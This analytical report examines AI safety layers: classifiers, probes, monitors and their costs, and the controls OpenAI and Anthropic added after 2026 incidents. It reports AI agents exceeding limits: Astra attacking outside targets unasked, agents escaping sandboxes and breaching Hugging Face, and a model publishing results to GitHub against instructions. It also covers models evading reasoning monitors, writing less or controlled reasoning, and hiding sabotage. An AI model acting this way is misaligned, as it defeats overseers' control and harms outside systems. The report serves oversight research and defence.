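The UK government's AI Security Institute tested what Astra does when nobody asks it to cause harm. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for these tests. A pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the Astra card, OpenAI gives lower figures for the institute's evaluation, perhaps because they come from another version of the model or the test. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the classifiers were off. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

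The model's remaining restraint thus depended heavily on how clearly the instructions set the limits. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it might behave better if it believed the targets were real. The institute was still investigating this.

In OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation, the models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI planted a vulnerable service outside the assigned target and ran both models without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The results may differ because the institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Astra is far more skilled. Neither test measures refusals directly, because no user had requested the attack. The relevant outer layer for this kind of risk is the monitor for misaligned behaviour.

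### A monitor with less to read

OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that another system is less able to tell what Astra did and why from evidence such as its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The monitor relies partly on this reasoning, but OpenAI described monitoring as an extra layer behind alignment.

For the Astra card, OpenAI tested monitors that read only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra was generally harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from reasoning alone and from reasoning and actions together, mainly because it wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out the revealing evidence.

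Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one exercise, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid them more clumsily.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with instructions such as alternating capital and small letters throughout the reasoning. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model with that much control could, in principle, write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else.

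When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems and hide the sabotage, Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that read everything. OpenAI's production monitoring did less well than the sensitive monitor because it sometimes didn't give the sabotage the top priority rating, which alerts the security team. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should remain easier to catch.

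OpenAI kept the monitor and extended it to outside users' agents. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations, but had not announced a replacement for this purpose. It promises not to accept further losses beyond an unpublished limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. The monitor now covers more traffic but catches less of what it looks for. That decline came from the guarded model rather than from a decision to relax the layer, so it isn't displacement as defined earlier.

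The loss also weakens some of the evidence for relying on alignment. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning could draw fewer flags without behaving better. The workplace tests are stronger evidence because they counted what the agents did.

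Anthropic faces a similar problem and replaced its monitor with a stronger one. In a test where models attempted secret side tasks, the earlier Mythos Preview evaded a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 about 15% of the time. Mythos 5.1 evaded the newer monitor, based on Opus 4.8, in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. The stronger monitor roughly matched the model's improvement but did little to reduce evasion.

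### Division of labour or dependence

It makes sense to train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and let classifiers handle the many ambiguous ones. A question about a software flaw may be routine from a defender and dangerous from an intruder, and Anthropic cites this overlap in explaining Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic can relax a classifier for a vetted laboratory in a day, but it would have to train another model to change the refusals.

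The outer layer can also strengthen the model's trained refusals. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic describes passing problems found by its detection systems to the teams that train the model.

Under this arrangement, a dual-use request that gets past the classifiers may meet no further resistance. Fable 5.1's classifiers seem hard to bypass. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying, without getting a complete exploit from Fable alone. But classifiers can also fail to run, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic. If that happened to Fable's cyber classifiers, the public would have access to something close to Mythos 5.1.

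This evidence suggests that trained refusals and outer filters both still provide substantial protection in biology, while safeguards for dual-use cyber work on Fable depend mostly on the outer filters. For misaligned behaviour, OpenAI relies more on the model itself than on its monitor, which has become less reliable. The published results do not establish that either company trained a model to refuse less because its classifiers had improved.

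Either company could test for this dependence by taking the harmful prompts that get past its classifiers, running them on the model without those classifiers, and publishing the share that the model refuses. Repeating the test with each release would show whether that share was falling.

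## The cost and upkeep of a safeguard stack

Trained refusals add almost nothing to the cost of a request, because the model is running anyway. Outer filters take computing power and staff time for as long as they stay in place. A developer may therefore want to retire an old filter even if it still stops some harmful requests, or rebuild it so that it costs less to run.

### What a layer costs

Compute is the easiest cost to measure, and the one developers publish most often. Anthropic's first input and output classifiers, for example, added 23.7% to compute costs. A check on the prompt may also delay the first word of the answer, and a check on the output may delay the rest. False refusals hurt users more than they hurt the operator, at least until users start to leave. Flags that go to human reviewers take staff time, and engineers have to keep checking that each layer still works.

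There seem to be no published production figures for how many seconds of delay safeguards add or how many hours people spend on review and maintenance. A rough calculation suggests that review could take significant time even if a classifier uses little compute. Anthropic's final classifier design refused about 500 of every million requests, so spending three minutes reviewing each refusal would take about 25 hours per million requests.

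In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers weighed false refusals against missed attacks by choosing each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The paper justifies this weighting on the grounds that real attacks are rare. A developer who gave missed attacks more weight might keep a layer that Google would drop.

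### Cheaper monitors

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways for Anthropic's monitors to reuse what the guarded model had already computed (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They looked only at prompts, which make up most of the text the model processes. They trained each monitor on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of which came from people attacking an earlier system.

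One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long document could have little effect on the result. Another scored each token, kept a running average that gave the newest score half the weight, and used the highest value that average reached. A third added a question about whether the prompt was harmful and read the activations after it. The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier that took its input from the preceding layers.

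They compared these monitors with separate classifiers that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model:

| Monitor | Compute overhead | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of whole prompt | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, running average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe with added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
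| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to the 25% classifier |

Three of the overheads are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. Retraining as many as 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

The running-average probe and the retrained layer also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. With a full-size classifier as the second stage, either could cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. The probe was the better choice when compute was very limited. It also avoided the delay that the retrained layer might cause by requiring the main model to process the added question.

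However, nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The human testers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the new monitors, which the researchers built on Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse against an attacker who targets them, partly because they sit inside the model under attack, and that the first stage of a cascade could be an easy target. Anthropic's later paid testing of a probe-first cascade partly addressed these concerns, but it used a different probe and model.

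Google found similar savings. A cascade that paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

### OpenAI's safety reasoner

OpenAI has devoted much more compute to a single layer. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which is an overhead of about 19% on the compute used for everything else (16/84). This is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, but OpenAI doesn't name the launches or explain what it counted as total compute.

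The money spent on the safety reasoner lets OpenAI change a policy in less time than it would take to retrain a conventional classifier. Such a classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. The safety reasoner takes the written policy as input each time and reasons about how it applies. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

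OpenAI uses small, fast models like those in its moderation service to choose what the reasoner reviews in subjects such as biology and self-harm. It sets them to miss as little as possible, even if they flag a lot of harmless text. Sometimes the reasoner works in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene if the reasoner finds something unsafe, but presumably the user may already have seen some of it.

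OpenAI also released an open version of the reasoner, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes. Developers can run it with their own policies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and get all of them right. The internal reasoner did so 52.2% of the time, and the open versions 46.3% and 43.6%. Accuracy on any single policy should be higher.

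OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so replacing an older kind of layer with a newer one is not always an improvement.

### What a cheap screen saves

The cost of a two-stage cascade is simple to calculate:

cost per request = cost of screen + share escalated × cost of classifier

Suppose a service receives a million requests. A screen uses one unit of compute per request and escalates 5% of them to a classifier that uses 100 units per request. The screen uses 1 million units in total and the classifier uses 50,000 × 100, or 5 million. Running the classifier on every request would use 100 million units, so the two-stage cascade uses 6% as much compute.

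Most of the remaining cost comes from escalated requests. Halving their share would save 2.5 million units, while making the screen free would save only 1 million. But if the developer halves the share by raising the screen's threshold, the screen will probably miss more harmful requests.

The example also shows why an old filter may be worth keeping when a much better classifier arrives. If the filter can serve as the screen, retiring it saves 1 million units on the filter and adds 95 million on the classifier. But if the filter stays as the screen, the stack will miss whatever the filter misses, as in the earlier cascade calculation.

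### Probes after a model update

OpenAI retrains its probes for each new model, but smaller updates can also change the activations that a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in a probe's AUC as a big drop.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in probe performance in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. It also left about one in seven probes with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. Probes that detect personal information were the most fragile, and probes that predict whether the model will refuse were the most stable.

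New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labelled examples. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and gave the converted activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though he counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the loss or brought the AUC above 0.70. A developer therefore has to recheck a probe after fine-tuning but may not have to rebuild it.

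AUC depends only on how prompts rank, so if an update raises every score equally, AUC stays the same but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this problem in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* by setting probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updating the underlying model.

In ten of the 18 main comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. The worst increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from an update that turned the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat assistant. In one comparison, between two versions of the Mistral assistant, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, so every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

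Most of the increases came from updates to base models, a kind of update that deployed products rarely undergo. In nine comparisons, mostly of models already trained as assistants, two probes flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update and one flagged less than half as many. The two groups of comparisons also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

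Resetting the threshold was an easy repair. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts on each updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them, which brought the false alarm rate back to its target on other prompts. But a new threshold can't restore a probe's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the worst case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. Duan's method of converting the activations often left the false alarm rate well off target, so a developer who uses it should check the threshold too.

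Keeping an old threshold after a model update can also greatly change the cost of a cascade. When Shire and Kim set the probes to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the update to the base version of Mistral-7B made its probe flag about five times as many. If that happened to the screen in the cost example, the cost would rise from 6 million units to about 26 million. With the update between the two Mistral assistants, the screen would escalate about a ninth as many requests, and the cost would fall to about 1.5 million. An operator who watched only the cost might welcome the saving and not notice that the screen was missing more harm.

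Probes may become easier to reuse across models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use activations measured relative to reference points. Its test for an outdated probe also uses a five-point fall in AUC, so it could miss the same threshold problem.

### When traffic, policies or judges change

A safeguard layer can become less effective even if the model it guards stays the same. Google's researchers found that a simple probe, which averaged over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those buried in very long prompts full of code. A company could lose most of such a probe's protection as soon as it started accepting longer documents.

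Training a more complex probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate on long attacks to about 1%, but was 22 times as expensive. The researchers then designed probes to detect short suspicious stretches. One of these, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks, so a better design avoided most of the expense.

Resetting the threshold doesn't always help when traffic changes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* set each detector's threshold separately for each collection of prompts, allowing it to flag 5% of the harmless ones. RoBERTa, a small language model trained as a classifier for the study, caught 96% of attacks similar to its training data but only 58% in a broader collection of harmful requests.

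The ranking of detectors also changed with the test set. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, did well on a standard set of injected instructions but caught only 0.3% of attacks in a harder collection, where the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had the best overall score on that collection. A developer who tested such a classifier only on ordinary traffic and then retired it could lose the best layer for cases where harmless prompts resemble attacks.

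Checking a threshold requires enough recent harmless examples. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors for AI agents had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks but caught only 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. A third benchmark had only 23 independent harmless examples. A monitor that flags none of 23 examples could still have an actual false alarm rate of 12%, so the paper's procedure set no threshold for that benchmark.

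Engineers have to relabel the stored cases whenever the policy changes, because the change makes some of the labels wrong. The company behind a hosted judge may also update it without notice, as Yang's tests of agent gates showed. Engineers can detect such an update by regularly running the same stored cases through the judge.

### When cost leads to removal

These developers have mostly responded to high compute use by redesigning their safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each kept a compute-intensive classifier or reasoner and put a lighter screen in front of it. Saving compute is a poor reason to remove a probe that adds about 0.1% to compute use, and removing a light screen may increase the total.

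Upkeep is a more plausible reason for removal, because engineers have to maintain every screen they add. A company with five probes on each of four models has 20 thresholds to recheck whenever it updates all the models. Two updates a year would require 40 checks, and retiring one type of probe would save eight of them. Anthropic dropped its output classifier to simplify its design, which fits this explanation, but one company's choice is weak evidence.

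A developer can also keep a layer running but stop checking it, which costs least in the short term and amounts to displacement. Automatic checks could make this less tempting. Shire and Kim tested one that uses the average and spread of a probe's scores on stored harmless prompts to estimate whether its false alarm rate has at least doubled or halved. The check detected 92% of such changes and correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Because it uses only harmless prompts, it can't show whether the probe still catches harmful ones. A developer would also need to keep a labelled set of harmful prompts and run the probe on it after each update. If that is too much work for an old probe, testing the stack without it and openly retiring it would be safer than continuing to count it as protection.

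## Controls added after the 2026 incidents, and rules on removing them

Companies often change safeguards without giving reasons, but a public failure puts pressure on them to explain what they had in place and what they are adding. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such failures in 2026. In the most serious ones, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

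Those agents were running in test environments where the companies had switched off the production classifiers to measure what the models could do. The incidents therefore show little about how well the safeguards around Astra or Claude work in ordinary use. They are more useful as evidence of what developers do with older controls when they urgently need new ones.

### Which layers failed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack, but the model also published them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing checks judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that added up to something nobody would have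 approved.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 while looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. By design, the agents ran without the production classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions. The network isolation was insufficient, and OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover this kind of research work.

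Some alerts went off beforehand. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, a security tool flagged unusual activity on June 27. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the tests could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service that supplied software packages to the test environments. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

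Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by one outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but someone had left access open by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the environment. The tests had no explicit limits in the prompt and no monitoring that could intervene.

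The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Before it came to light, the office of Representative Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to September 2. That may be a typo for September 20, because OpenAI says it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after pausing it.

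### What the companies changed

| Episode | Added | Strengthened | Replaced or removed | Work suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Monitor that follows a whole session, tests built from real failures, better view of sessions for users | Training to remember instructions over long sessions | Safety system "rebuilt", with no account of what happened to the older checks | Internal access to the model |
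| OpenAI after Hugging Face | Monitoring of reasoning in research training and tests, second layer of network isolation, tripwires, automated attacks on its own defences | Sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), alignment training, incident response | Shared package service and shared login details removed | ExploitGym, all use of the main model involved, two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
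| OpenAI in September | None named | Network limits, monitoring, shutdown systems | Internet access for frontier training removed | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
| Anthropic after July | Classifier that blocks escape attempts, rules for outside testers | Sandboxes, later review of transcripts | None named | Outside cyber tests, internal ones briefly, higher-risk training environments |

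Some controls in the table were unfinished when the companies announced them. OpenAI's list of "changes made" after the Hugging Face incident includes tools it was still developing, such as one for halting tests across the company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring as a cascade. Probes check every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, which is enough to create pressure to reduce it later.

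OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure about an alert. In June, the test continued while they investigated. Now, if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. The handling of unresolved cases matters here, as it does in the BARBICAN gateway, because a monitor with the same accuracy can prevent more harm if uncertainty leads to a pause.

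Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to build a modified version for training, because a model that gets blocked during training may learn to evade the classifier. Using a safeguard during training can therefore make it less effective later, even if it works well at first.

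Both companies also looked at the tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it, which could prevent some escape attempts without adding another filter.

### Accumulation with a few removals

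OpenAI and Anthropic mostly added controls rather than replacing them, and neither reports switching off an older safeguard because a new one had made it unnecessary. But much of what they added was a kind of control they already used, extended to places that had lacked it. For example, OpenAI already monitored internal coding agents, and Anthropic already watched some high-risk tests as they ran, though it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A count of new controls would therefore exaggerate how many new kinds of protection the companies gained.

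The clearest removal was of the shared package service, which had been partly a safety measure. OpenAI had set it up so that test environments could obtain software without contacting public sites directly. Agents used it to get out of those environments, and OpenAI removed it from the affected research environment. The principle that an extra layer can't let more harm through doesn't apply to a layer that an agent can take over, so removing such a layer may make the system safer.

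Anthropic also retired shared internal services and old infrastructure configurations during a security campaign that began in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of this work came before the July disclosures, and Anthropic doesn't describe the retired items as safeguards.

OpenAI's changes to its long-running model are harder to classify. OpenAI rebuilt the safety system around a monitor that follows the whole session, but it doesn't say whether the action-by-action checks still run at full strength. The first version of the new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less "without weakening the safeguards". Outsiders can't check that claim because OpenAI published no detection rates from before and after the tuning.

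OpenAI's restriction on internet access is the clearest case of a control that it loosened and then tightened. On July 20, the company blocked all outbound connections from the affected research environment. By late August, its plan allowed some research work to use a controlled internet service, case by case. After the September escape, it barred internet access for frontier-model training. A configuration error caused the escape, so the earlier loosening may not have contributed.

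These announcements are weak evidence that no displacement took place, since a company explaining a failure has little reason to mention an old control it has stopped maintaining. The reports do describe some neglect, though. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which weakened the protection.

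### Tests of the older controls

Both companies tested whether safeguards they already used elsewhere would have stopped the incidents. These tests are the closest thing to a check on whether an older control is still useful.

OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the risky ExploitGym answers. In preliminary experiments, it ran models with the system prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. These models attacked systems outside the assigned target less than 1% as often as under the lighter setup used for research. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which one reduced the attacks. Its automatic reviewer, another Codex safeguard, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

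OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting this attack is an easier test than detecting a new one. The monitor may also work less well on Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning.

In September, Anthropic published a more detailed comparison covering three of its four incidents:

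| Control | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks risky actions | Blocked | Mostly missed | Blocked |
| New monitors that review reasoning afterwards | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| New monitors that block escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The new reasoning monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. Auto mode caught that incident but largely missed the one involving the research model. Together, the two controls would have caught all three incidents, so retiring auto mode once the reasoning monitors were added would have reduced coverage. Three incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they show that the two controls don't always miss the same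 cases.

The cyber classifiers' perfect result is weak evidence that they can tell an escape from legitimate hacking. They triggered early in every transcript, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore also scored the model's actions without the instructions, and each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But the assigned exercise also consisted of hacking. A classifier that blocks all hacking would stop every legitimate test as well as every escape, so Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cyber evaluations. The results don't measure how useful the classifiers are in products, or suggest that the new monitors could replace them there.

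Neither company describes running its new stack with an older safeguard removed, so these tests don't show what that safeguard still adds to the others.

OpenAI tested its combined defences during the September pause by having teams of agents try to break out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the exercise also provided evidence about its existing protections. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, but OpenAI found no route that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This suggests that the monitors were still useful when the isolation failed, but it doesn't show which monitors mattered.

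The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

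### What a removal would require

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has no specific procedure for withdrawing a single safeguard, but several of its general rules could apply if OpenAI wanted to retire, for example, the topic classifier that screens biology requests to Astra.

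OpenAI must keep the remaining risk acceptable. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. If the reasoning for Astra relied on the topic classifier, losing the classifier ought to be one of those conditions. Removing it could then require a new justification, but only if someone recognized that the removal met the condition.

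Removing a safeguard could also lead to a new risk assessment. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reassesses the risks and updates its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting those risks. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. Removing a safeguard isn't among them, though it would fit the general wording.

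OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Retiring a filter doesn't change the model's capabilities, so OpenAI could overlook it in this review.

OpenAI's clearest duty to give notice covers changes to the framework itself. It presents material changes to a board committee and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days. But the framework mentions classifiers only as a general type of monitoring tool, so OpenAI could retire the topic classifier without changing the framework, and therefore without publishing anything under this rule.

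Under the framework, the test is whether the total risk is acceptable, so OpenAI could also replace the classifier with a similar one or a different kind of control, or remove it without a replacement if the other layers were sufficient. This flexibility is useful because a rule that protected each named classifier might have forced Anthropic to keep its original pair after it had built a system that used far less compute. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to test the stack without the old layer before deciding.

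These rules apply mainly to models that OpenAI has released. They cover internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. After the incidents, OpenAI asked California to amend the law, SB 53, to require monitoring during training and evaluation. The company also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework, a separate safety policy, to cover safeguards in training and deployment together. Both proposals would widen where safeguards apply, but neither, as described so far, sets a test for removing one.

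### Broken promises and missing filters

Companies can also withdraw a commitment without switching off any technical control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that developers' policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate, and that developers may update these policies. Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version, 3.0, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

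With that change, Anthropic gave up a promise that outsiders could hold it to when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. The change left classifiers and sandboxes as they were, and Anthropic still paused some of its training and testing that summer without the old pledge. Engineers can't measure the loss of the promise by testing the system with harmful prompts, but it could affect whether the company waits for a missing safeguard or continues without it.

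The Next Web reported an 11-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers for contractor traffic. This was the opposite case, because the company's promises stayed in place while a control was missing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its past risk assessment after disclosing it. A rule requiring a reason for every removal wouldn't have caught the gap if nobody had decided to remove anything. Anthropic might have caught it by regularly sending a known harmful request through each route to Claude and checking that a classifier stopped it.
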